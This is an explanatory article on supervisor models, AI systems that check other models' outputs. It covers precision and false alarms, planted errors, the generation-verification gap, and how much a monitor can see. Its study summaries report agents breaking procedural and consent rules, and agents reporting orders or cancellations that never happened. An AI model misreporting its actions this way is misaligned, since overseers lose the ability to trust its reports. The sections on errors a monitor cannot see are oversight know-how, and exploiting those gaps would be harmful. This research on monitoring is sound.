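# Supervisor models: using one AI model to find errors in another's output

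## What a supervisor model does and how its accuracy is measured

A supervisor model is an AI model that checks the output of another AI model, called the worker model, for errors. The output can be an answer, a program or a report. The supervisor can come from a different company than the worker, or it can be the same model running in a separate session, where it receives the answer without the conversation that led to it. A flag is the supervisor's statement that an output contains an error. Other names for the supervisor in research papers include judge, reviewer, critic, verifier and monitor. Most of these papers are about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

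Such checks are already routine. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) lists four uses: models grade benchmarks (the standard tests of AI ability), filter the text on which later models train, supply the reward signal during training, and monitor deployed systems. The code-hosting company GitHub reports in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that its Copilot assistant has done more than 60 million reviews, and GitHub (2026) has extended the tool to code changes written by bots, including its own coding agent. Microsoft offers business customers research reports that OpenAI's GPT drafts and Anthropic's Claude checks and improves. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) reported that this is the default when users let the software choose the model.

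Outside such products, the practice is looser. In a survey by the software vendor Databox (2026), 37% of business users counted asking a different AI the same question as verification. This compares two answers but is not supervision, because the second model is never given the first model's output.

### From an answer to a verdict

Engineers describe digital circuits in register-transfer level code, and language models now draft some of it. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models review such code. The worker writes a module, one self-contained block of a circuit, to meet a written specification. The supervisor receives the specification, the module, and an instruction to judge the code without repairing it. It cannot run the code. It returns a verdict (correct, buggy or abstain), a confidence and a short reason. People or software then decide whether to simulate the module,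 return it to the worker or hand it to an engineer. Other set-ups also give the supervisor the worker's intermediate steps, the records the worker consulted, or a checklist of errors, and may ask it to give the location and type of any error.

The simplest check gives a yes/no verdict. A score is more flexible because whoever runs the system can choose the cutoff. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) audits a production system that answers questions by querying a database. Each answer gets a score that combines fixed checks, a judging model and the agreement among five attempts at the question. The system shows answers that score 0.80 or above, adds a warning to those between 0.60 and 0.80, and withholds those below 0.60. To measure a score's accuracy without choosing a cutoff, researchers compute AUROC, the chance that a randomly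 drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one. Random scoring would give 0.5, and this system's score reached 0.62 on the first of two public test sets.

A critique explains in words what is wrong, so it also helps a person reviewing the same output. The explanation can be wrong even when the verdict is right. Mahmud checked the explanations behind every correct "buggy" verdict and found that 94% named the real defect. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy modules but explained only 41% correctly. Explanations matched verdicts more closely in ordinary software. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) examined 3,643 correct rejections of buggy programs, and the explanation identified the defect in 99.5% of them. Researchers had planted those defects, whereas most of Mahmud's came from models' failed attempts at the task, and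 a single deliberate change may be easier to name.

The order of verdict and explanation also affects accuracy. In 15 of Mahmud's cases, a model gave its verdict, then worked through the logic and reached the opposite conclusion. One model judged a module correct, then explained that the module computed the wrong logical function. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 points in three models that had answered briefly. Telling them to trace the logic but still give the verdict first did not help.

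In a step-by-step check, the supervisor goes through the worker's actions one at a time and identifies the one that went wrong. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk where a scripted agent looks up an order, reads the refund policy, confirms eligibility, issues the refund and replies. A mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5 14B, checked these runs step by step and flagged 257 of 300 faulty ones, but gave the wrong error type for 74 of the 257. Anyone who sorts flags by error type therefore needs to measure separately how often the type is correct. A supervisor can also return a corrected version, as in Microsoft's reports, and its changes then show what it considered wrong.

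### Self-review and fixed programs

A worker rereading its own answer in the same conversation is not a supervisor in the sense used here. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handle the same error in their own output and in text from someone else. Most models corrected the outside error more readily, a gap known as the self-correction blind spot. The gap averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and appending the word "Wait" to the faulty output reduced it by 89.3%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) takes these figures as a sign that the ability to self-correct is present but suppressed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed.

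It is less clear whether using a new session is enough to solve the problem. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had a model review 30 pieces of code and documentation, both in the session that produced them and in a new one. The new session scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that combines errors found with false flags, and the original session scored 27.1%. Chance could easily explain that difference. The experiment was small, the new session also lacked the original request, and Song discarded one run whose records looked unreliable.

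Unlike a supervisor, a fixed program, such as a suite of software tests, applies only the rules somebody wrote down and gives the same verdict every time. Mohammadi's eight-rule checker caught every fault of four types, with no false alarms on 100 correct runs. It caught none of the 50 replies containing an invented promise to the customer, because no rule checked the wording. Qwen2.5 14B could read the wording, but it flagged only 9 of the 50.

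### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and precision

The detection rate, which papers also call recall or sensitivity, is the share of faulty outputs that the supervisor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real error, or how likely a given flag is to be right. It also depends on how common errors are, so it can't be calculated from the other two rates alone.

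Suppose a worker produces 1,000 outputs and 2% of them are wrong. The supervisor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

- Of the 20 wrong outputs, it flags 18 and misses 2.
- Of the 980 correct outputs, it flags 49.
- It raises 67 flags in all, and 18 of them are real, so precision is 27%.

Nearly three flags in four are false, even though the supervisor catches almost everything. The flags still carry information, since a flagged output is 13 times as likely to be wrong as an output picked at random. So does silence: among the 933 outputs without a flag only 2 are wrong, about 0.2%. In general, if *w* is the share of wrong outputs, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

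precision = *wd* / (*wd* + (1 − *w*)*f*).

The same supervisor gives very different precision as *w* changes:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Real flags per 10,000 outputs | False flags per 10,000 outputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 75% | 6,750 | 125 | 98% |

When errors are rare, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. In the worked example, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% increases precision only from 27% to 29%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% increases it from 27% to 65%. Precision also depends on how common errors are. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) estimates that the strongest of six supervisors would have a precision of 25% if 1% of cases were faulty and 63% if 5% were.

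A low false-alarm rate is also hard to establish. Qwen2.5 14B, checking each step, flagged none of Mohammadi's 100 correct runs, but with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. At that rate, with 5% of runs faulty, precision would be 55%, compared with 100% if the true rate were zero.

### Supervisors that flag everything

A supervisor that flags every output has a detection rate of 100%, but it also rejects every correct output. In Mahmud's study, GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the buggy modules and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5%, so GPT-4.1 looks slightly better on detection rate alone. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct modules, while Haiku rejected 1.8%. Together, the twelve models in the study made 325 false rejections and missed 59 bugs, on equal numbers of correct and buggy modules.

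Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not solve this problem when most of the test set is faulty. Three quarters of Mohammadi's 400 runs contained a fault. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400, including every correct run, and so was right 74% of the time. Its F1, the harmonic mean of detection rate and precision, was 0.85. If only 2% of the outputs had errors, flagging nearly everything would make it right about 2% of the time. When errors are rare, a supervisor can also score high accuracy without flagging anything. In the worked example, such a supervisor is right on 980 of 1,000 outputs, while the one that catches 18 of the 20 errors is right on only 949.

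Paired discrimination deals with the problem by pairing each faulty output with a correct version that is identical except for the error. The supervisor judges the two separately. Its score is the number of pairs in which it flags only the faulty version, minus the number in which it flags only the correct one, divided by the total number of pairs. A supervisor that flags only the faulty version in every pair scores 1. One that flags everything, flags nothing or flags at random scores 0, and Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.01.

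Subtracting the overall false-alarm rate from the overall detection rate can overstate how well a supervisor distinguishes faulty runs from correct ones. When Qwen2.5 14B read only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged 61% of faulty runs and 33% of correct ones, a difference of 28 points, but its paired discrimination was 0.16. The model flagged some kinds of case far more often than others, whether or not they contained a fault. For instance, it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds. Certain faults could occur only in refund cases, so some of the flags on runs with those faults were not caused by the fault.

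Paired discrimination cannot replace precision. A supervisor with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate on matched twins scores 0.85, and so does one with rates of 95% and 10%. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the first supervisor's precision is 27% and the second's is 16%.

### Planted errors as ground truth

All of these measures require ground truth, which is the correct verdict on each output, known independently of the supervisor. Human experts can supply it, but they are slow and make mistakes. The common alternative is to deliberately insert an error into an output known to be correct. The experimenter then knows the location and type of the error and can use the original as the correct version for comparison. Software engineers have used this method, called mutation testing, to check their tests for half a century.

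The method gives a false-alarm rate only if the starting material is correct. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, altered or deleted text in ten published psychology papers to create ten errors in each. The best of the systems tested caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. The experiment doesn't measure precision, because the papers also had flaws of their own that nobody had catalogued. The best system made 512 comments, and it is unknown how many of those that didn't identify a planted error were justified.

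Even a fixed program can supply wrong ground truth. Mahmud found that six of 120 modules failed their simulation for technical reasons although their logic was sound. Those six accounted for half of the apparent misses before Mahmud removed them.

In Mahmud's test on 42 circuit designs, supervisors missed natural bugs more often than planted ones. The twelve models together missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 bugs that a code-writing model had produced by itself. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug may change one visible symbol, while a natural one sits inside code that a model generated to look right.

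Venkat and Anjali found a much wider gap. Their system withheld 70% to 90% of the answers where they had planted the kinds of errors its judging model was meant to catch, but only 43.7% of the answers the worker got wrong on its own. It also withheld 35.7% of correct answers, so it distinguished natural errors from correct answers only weakly. Another model labelled which answers were wrong, and a later version of that model was noticeably more lenient, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

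Smaller comparisons also suggest that planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. Qwen2.5 14B flagged 44 of 50 runs that Mohammadi had cut short on purpose, but 6 of 13 in which a real agent had stopped early. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every peer-review system did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that an LLM had inserted into papers. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues planted typing errors, reversed meanings and absurd sentences in 150 academic papers, and found that the model missed the plausible corruptions most often. The model also reported absurdities that appeared in none of the documents, such as a "telepathic squirrel".

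This does not mean that planted errors are inherently easier to find. The models caught nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, but deleting necessary information made the next set harder. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak also sampled evenly across categories of error, and nobody knows how often each category occurs in real papers. A detection rate on planted errors therefore describes performance on those errors in that mix. On the evidence so far, it is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate for real papers.

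False-alarm rates depend less on how errors are planted, because they are measured on the untouched outputs. On Mahmud's 42 designs, the models rejected the correct modules 22% of the time in one comparison and 21% in the other. But false-alarm rates do depend on how closely the untouched outputs resemble what the worker normally produces. Qwen2.5 14B raised no false alarms on Mohammadi's scripted runs, but it flagged 4 of 47 real agent runs in which the rule checker had found nothing wrong. All four contained a repeated tool call.

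## Why checking can be easier than producing

A supervisor is often no more capable than the worker it checks, and it can be the same model. Its verdict still adds information if recognising a good output takes less skill or effort than producing one. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. It is large for some tasks and absent for others.

### A counterexample and its certificate

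One of the largest gaps on record appeared in July 2026, in algebra. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn *n* complex numbers into *n* others by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be undone in a small region around any point. According to the conjecture, a single polynomial formula then undoes it everywhere. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a map for which this fails, using the company's model Claude Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. With *u* = 1 + *xy*, the map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to three numbers:

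- *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The mathematician Terence Tao goes through the example in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. A brief calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no formula can recover the input from the output. Checking the points takes only arithmetic with fractions. At the second point, *u* is −1/2, so the first number is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are 0. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked version dated July 20, the day of the announcement.

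Finding the map was harder. Its formulas have degree seven, so the determinant could have had degree 18, and about 1,300 of its coefficients had to cancel. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found such a map. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

The three points are a certificate, meaning extra information that makes a claim quick to check. Without them, a checker would have to solve the equations to find two inputs with the same output.

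Computer scientists describe this kind of difference with two classes of problem. P contains the yes/no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains those where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in such a time. Satisfiability is a famous problem in NP. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains it with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its position. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the list, but finding one that satisfies every rule may require searching a space that doubles with each added switch. Ten switches allow about 1,000 settings, and a few hundred allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

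Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so even here the claim that finding a solution is fundamentally harder than checking one is only a conjecture. A stronger conjecture from 1999, the exponential time hypothesis, held that the time to solve satisfiability must grow exponentially with the number of switches. In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation by one of its models, with a computer-checked proof, and outside experts began to review it. Refuting the hypothesis would not make P equal to NP (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*).

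The analogy between NP problems and supervisor models is useful but limited. A problem in NP has an exact checking procedure, while a supervisor model can get even a short check wrong. A certificate is also guaranteed only when the answer is "yes". One working setting proves that the rules are compatible, but nobody knows of a short certificate that would always prove that they are incompatible. Most of what supervisors read comes without any certificate. If a worker reports that a delivery route is the shortest possible, the supervisor can quickly add up its length, but it may have to repeat the whole search to confirm that no other route is shorter.

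### One flaw against no flaws

The Jacobian conjecture was a claim about every map of a certain kind, so one counterexample refuted it. The claim that an output contains no errors likewise covers every step, figure and citation. A supervisor can disprove it by identifying one error, but to establish that it is true, the supervisor has to judge every part of the output correctly.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier that checks step-by-step reasoning one step at a time. The definition assumes that each step can be judged from the problem and the preceding steps alone. The verifier accepts a solution only if every step passes. Otherwise, it returns the position of the first step that failed.

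If a supervisor rejects a solution whenever it flags any step, small error rates add up quickly. A supervisor that wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, independently of one another, will pass a flawless 20-step solution 82% of the time but a flawless 100-step solution only 37% of the time. Flags on long outputs can therefore often be false. But if a flag names a step, a reader can check that step without having to trust the supervisor.

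When a supervisor reports no errors, the reader has nothing specific to check. The only direct way to confirm the verdict is to check the whole output again, so its value depends on the supervisor's detection rate and on how often the worker makes mistakes. In the earlier worked example, 2% of the worker's outputs were wrong, and only about 0.2% of those that passed were wrong. If half of the outputs were wrong, 9.5% of those passed by the same supervisor would be wrong.

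Some flags lack this advantage too. A flag that doesn't identify the error is no easier to confirm than a verdict that there are no errors. A flag about an omission is also awkward to confirm, because someone has to read the whole report to show that it never mentions, for example, a side effect. This may partly explain why all seven planted errors that every system missed in Litvak's peer-review test were omissions.

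A supervisor can do more harm by accepting a wrong step than by rejecting a correct one. The system can build on an accepted error and amplify it, as Balcan and colleagues note, whereas after a false rejection it can often just ask the worker to try again. This is a reason to prefer strict supervisors, but Balcan and colleagues also prove that, for some classes of verifier, tolerating one extra wrong acceptance during learning can prevent an arbitrarily large number of false rejections.

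### Three kinds of task

Pointing out a flaw settles whether an output is wrong only if people agree on what counts as a flaw. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) sorts tasks by the information that determines the right output.

| Kind of task | What determines the right output | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly checkable | The task statement alone | Formal proofs, arithmetic, code with a complete specification |
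| Checkable against a source | The task statement plus information that exists elsewhere | Factual questions, code with an ambiguous specification, medical diagnosis |
| Contested | Partly the taste or values of whoever judges | Creative writing, open-ended advice |

Majumdar uses the terms "fully verifiable", "ideally verifiable" and "unverifiable". More than one output can be correct, as when many different programs meet the same specification.

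The distinction has a mathematical form. Let *H*(*Y*) be the uncertainty about the right output *Y* before anyone reads the task, in bits, and let *I*(*X*;*Y*) be the part of it that the task statement *X* removes. The ratio *R* = *I*(*X*;*Y*)/*H*(*Y*) is a ceiling on reliability for every model, however large, because processing the input cannot add information that the input lacks. The remainder has two parts:

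1 − *R* = *s* + *j*

Here *s* is the share of the uncertainty that an obtainable source would remove, and *j* is the share that depends on the judge. Suppose four outputs are equally likely at first, which is two bits of uncertainty. The task statement removes one bit, a style guide would remove another half bit, and the last half bit depends on the editor's taste. The ceiling is then 50% without the style guide and 75% with it, and no other document would raise it further.

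When a task can be checked against a source, the source works like a certificate. A supervisor with a patient's test results can check a diagnosis it could not have checked from the symptoms alone. Majumdar presents this as a similarity to NP, not a formal equivalence, since a task can have one definite answer that no computer could find in reasonable time.

Nobody can measure *s* and *j* directly, so deciding which kind of task a real one is takes judgement. Many outputs also combine several kinds. A medical report may contain a dose calculation, a claim about what a guideline recommends, and advice on whether the treatment is worth its side effects. A supervisor's verdict on the dose deserves more trust than its verdict on the advice. How accurate supervisors prove to be when measured in each field is a separate question, because a model can fail at a check that is possible in principle.

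### What an exact check leaves open

In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and a program called the kernel checks every logical step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean version of the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In 24 days, dozens of AI agents directed by Axiom's staff turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the problems this exposed in the published arguments were minor, such as typographical errors, errors in tables and missing hypotheses. Another 34 were noteworthy departures from the published record that the team had to resolve.

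The most substantial of these involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the results on which the classification depends. Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion that the theorem's 1986 proof relied on (Cook 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). The theorem is still true, and Axiom proved it another way. So a flaw in an argument, including one a supervisor finds in a step of a report, does not show that the conclusion is false.

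According to the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, the kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement as written. It does not check whether the statement means what its author intended. The statement may have conditions that nothing can satisfy, so that anything follows from them, or it may cover less than the mathematician claims. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is easy to write a complicated formula and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" when it is something else.

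Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds.

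Formal code can also cover less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, and the main theorem in its code is a corollary in the paper.

The statement of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Many of them define the sporadic groups, the 26 groups outside the infinite families. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. The blogger thinks that by far the best evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's code proves the statement. If a group were missing or misdefined, the theorem would probably be false, and then no proof would pass.

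Exact checking has still reduced what someone has to read and judge from 43.1 million lines to 5,600. The remaining job is to check the definitions against the published ones. Exact checking can also require a lot of computing power. The same blogger could not compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until the company provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

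### Tasks on which competent judges disagree

Majumdar argues that no deterministic checker, meaning one that always gives the same verdict on the same input, can be perfect for contested tasks. If two editors receive the same brief and headline, one may accept the headline while the other rejects it. A checker that sees only the brief and the headline has to give one verdict, so it will disagree with one of the editors. The same problem arises whenever two judges would accept different sets of outputs, because the set the checker accepts cannot match both. Choosing verdicts at random would not help, because a random verdict would also disagree with somebody some of the time.

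This argument treats "correct" as "acceptable to this judge", so it does not apply where one of the judges is simply mistaken. It also assumes that the checker does not know which judge it is working for, and that the judges differ in what they accept. Majumdar's formal version is too broad because it starts from *j* > 0, which means only that the judges would produce different outputs themselves. Two editors could write different headlines and each be happy with the other's, so *j* would be above zero but a checker could still agree with both.

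The result also doesn't quantify the errors. If 90% of editors would accept a headline, a supervisor that passes it agrees with most of them, but if editors are evenly split, either verdict agrees with only half. Telling the supervisor whose standard applies, for instance by giving it a newspaper's style guide, can reduce the problem because the supervisor can check some disputed points against the guide. Even in tasks where people disagree about quality, many mistakes are not in dispute, such as a character whose name changes halfway through a story.

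### Generating, recognising and explaining

Even where a check is possible, a particular model may be no better at checking than at producing. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, who also tested whether critiques help people find flaws, proposed a way to compare three abilities on one scale:

- Generation (G) is the average quality of a single answer.
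- Discrimination (D) is the quality of the answer that comes out best when the model writes *N* answers and a discriminator, a model trained to predict whether an answer has faults, scores them.
- Critique (C) is the quality of the answer that comes out best when the choice depends on how severe the critique of each answer is.

If D is higher than G, the model can recognise better answers than it usually writes. If D is higher than C, it detects faults that it cannot or does not put into words. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models might have such unstated knowledge. The comparison somewhat favoured C, because humans checked whether the critiques were valid and the discriminator had no such help. C was therefore higher than D on simple tasks.

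Newer models seem better at explaining the faults they find, judging by the high share of correct explanations in Mahmud's study of circuit code. But that study does not repeat the 2022 comparison, because its figure excludes faults that a model detected but did not flag.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, used a similar design for short fiction. Two small open models, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, wrote *N* stories for each prompt, compared their own stories in pairs and picked the one with the most wins. The chosen stories did better than single drafts from *N* = 2 onwards, by a margin that grew with *N* and was larger for the 8B model. GPT-5.2 judged the stories, so the results may partly reflect preferences it shares with the Qwen models. But human readers also chose stories from a version of the 4B model trained on such comparisons over the original model's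 stories 70.5% of the time. A supervisor's usual task is closer to deciding whether a single story is good enough, which is harder than picking the better of two.

The benefit of producing several answers depends on the checker. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. With *p* = 10% and 20 attempts, that is 88%. If any attempt is right, an exact checker will find it, but a majority vote will miss it whenever some wrong answer is more common.

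### Facts that a model can check but not produce

With facts, researchers can trace the gap between checking and producing to the training text. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. They then asked the models to produce the answer, confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one. Every model learned to verify before it learned to generate, and for a while models could judge answers well above chance but produce almost none. With more training the gap usually closed, although it persisted throughout in one small model, Phi-4 Mini. Verifying is probably easier to learn because the model only has to choose between two words, whereas producing an answer requires the right sequence from an entire vocabulary.

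When the models then trained on unrelated facts, the gap between producing and verifying opened again. Their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, but their ability to verify them declined slowly and then levelled off.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked two commercial models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, about real share index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When little text about an event existed, the models could neither produce nor verify the fact. With more text they could verify it, and with plenty they could do both. They never became able to do both for the lottery numbers.

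For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time. When asked to check a proposed score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and the model judges each proposal separately. It accepts only the right score 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither. So when it accepts exactly one of the two, that one is right about 97% of the time, even though the model produces the right score itself only half the time. Checking works less well when the wrong answer is plausible, since "London" is harder to reject as the capital of France than "Banana".

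Checking can be harder than producing when a fact has changed. Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned an invented fact and trained them on a version with a new answer. The models then produced the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both. The same model could therefore answer correctly as a worker and approve an outdated answer as a supervisor. The training text contained no statement that the old answer was now wrong, and news about real changes seldom contains one either.

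The commercial models showed a milder form of this on the weekly Billboard song chart. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than they were to reject a random song from the top ten. More reasoning did not close the gap between verifying and producing, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether access to an up-to-date source would solve the problem.

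## What the supervisor gets to see

A supervisor can check an output only against the material it receives. In Mohammadi's simulated support desk, the worker has to confirm that an order is eligible before issuing a refund. If the worker skips this check and the order happens to be eligible for a full refund, the customer gets the right amount and an ordinary reply. A supervisor that reads only the request and the reply cannot detect the mistake.

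### Errors outside the supervisor's view

Mohammadi and Ghafouri both turn this into a short proof. Let *r* be a faulty run, *r*₀ its correct twin, and *V*(*r*) the view, meaning everything about the run that the supervisor receives. The supervisor flags any given view *v* with some probability *p*(*v*). On average, its paired discrimination is then

*p*(*V*(*r*)) − *p*(*V*(*r*₀)).

If the error leaves the view unchanged, *V*(*r*) equals *V*(*r*₀) and the difference is zero, however capable the model is and whatever instructions it gets. The verdict also cannot depend on a requirement the supervisor isn't shown.

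The supervisor can still have a high detection rate on such errors. Four of Mohammadi's six error types leave the reply identical to the correct twin's. Qwen2.5 14B, reading only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the error type, and flagged their twins equally often. In October Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that serves the model. The detection rates fell to between 20% and 26%, one of them by 54 points, although the supervisor's input was the same. Paired discrimination was zero both times.

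The proof does not cover a supervisor that can look things up, since it can fetch the missing record and so change what it sees. The proof also applies only to twins. In ordinary use, a supervisor that sees only replies might flag faulty runs somewhat more often than correct ones, if workers tend to make more errors on requests that look suspicious. Its flags could then help someone choose which runs to inspect, though the supervisor would not be detecting the errors themselves.

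Hidden errors can be common. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act for patients over many steps. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921. Many acted before they had the necessary evidence, and most of the permission failures concerned the patient's consent. The share of successful runs with a violation rose from 11% on the easiest cases to 45% on the hardest. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, but broke a rule in 36% of them, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

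These violations vary in importance. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an agent that correctly added two prices itself when the rules required a calculator tool. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines 32 airline-support runs by GPT-5 that earned full marks but were flagged by a judging model. Thirty contained real violations. In some, the customer confirmed a transfer or cancellation, but the agent never made the tool call to carry it out.

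### A test on clinical agents

Ghafouri measured how much each additional kind of evidence helps supervisors, using agents that work with electronic health records. The tasks come from MedAgentBench, a simulated records server with 100 de-identified patients and 300 tasks written by physicians. Ghafouri added 15 medication tasks because only three of the originals required a medication order. Two open models attempted every task twice. Ghafouri kept only the runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Where no suitable agent run existed, Ghafouri used a scripted one, for a total of 193 correct runs.

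Ghafouri then copied these runs and planted one error in each copy, making 416 faulty runs with eight types of error. Another 60 copies had only harmless changes, such as reordered fields. Six open-weight supervisors judged all of the runs separately, at four levels of evidence:

- the task and the agent's final answer
- the same, plus the agent's tool calls, which are the requests and orders it sent to the records server
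- the same, plus the server's actual responses
- the same, plus the agent's own reasoning

The results below are averages over the six supervisors, which had instructions to examine each step for errors.

| Evidence | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| + tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
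| + record responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| + agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When Ghafouri asked for an overall judgement instead, supervisors that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs, and their discrimination between correct and incorrect runs was again about zero.

The proof predicts the zero only for errors that leave the answer unchanged, since the supervisor could see errors that change it. But a wrong potassium level looks as plausible as the right one unless the supervisor has a record to compare it with. A supervisor therefore needs to see both the error and something that contradicts it.

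Supervisors could catch some mistakes from the tool calls alone, such as a dose ten times too high. Adding the record responses raised discrimination by a further 0.39 overall, and by 0.64 for values the agent had misreported. It also cut false alarms from 39% to 7%, probably because supervisors could now confirm details they could previously only doubt.

### Which clinical errors supervisors missed

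With the full run in view, average discrimination was 0.75, but it varied with the type of error. The table gives detection rates.

| Planted error | Runs | Rule-based checker | Average of six supervisors | Majority of supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Decision contradicts the lab result | 60 | 100% | 78% | 85% |
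| Required lab check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 71% | 84% | 87% |

Discrimination was between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, and between 0.45 and 0.74 for the other four error types. Supervisors flagged 95% of skipped lab checks, but discrimination for this type was in the lower range, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct twins. Supervisors were generally worse at recognising missing actions than wrong values, and they have a similar weakness with omissions in clinical notes.

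Misreported values were the exception among wrong values, and the hardest type of error to detect. The majority vote did worse on them than the average supervisor, because a vote discards the flags of the few supervisors that notice an error most of them miss. Ghafouri read 40 of the verdicts that wrongly called a run safe. In nine, the supervisor wrote in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record, but did not treat this as a reason to flag the run.

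Mohammadi's supervisor, Qwen2.5 14B, also accepted invented promises. In one run, the reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the records contained no subscription. The model went through all six steps and approved the run with a confidence of 0.92. In 11 of its 41 misses on such replies, it mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it. Showing it the steps did not measurably change how well it caught errors in the reply.

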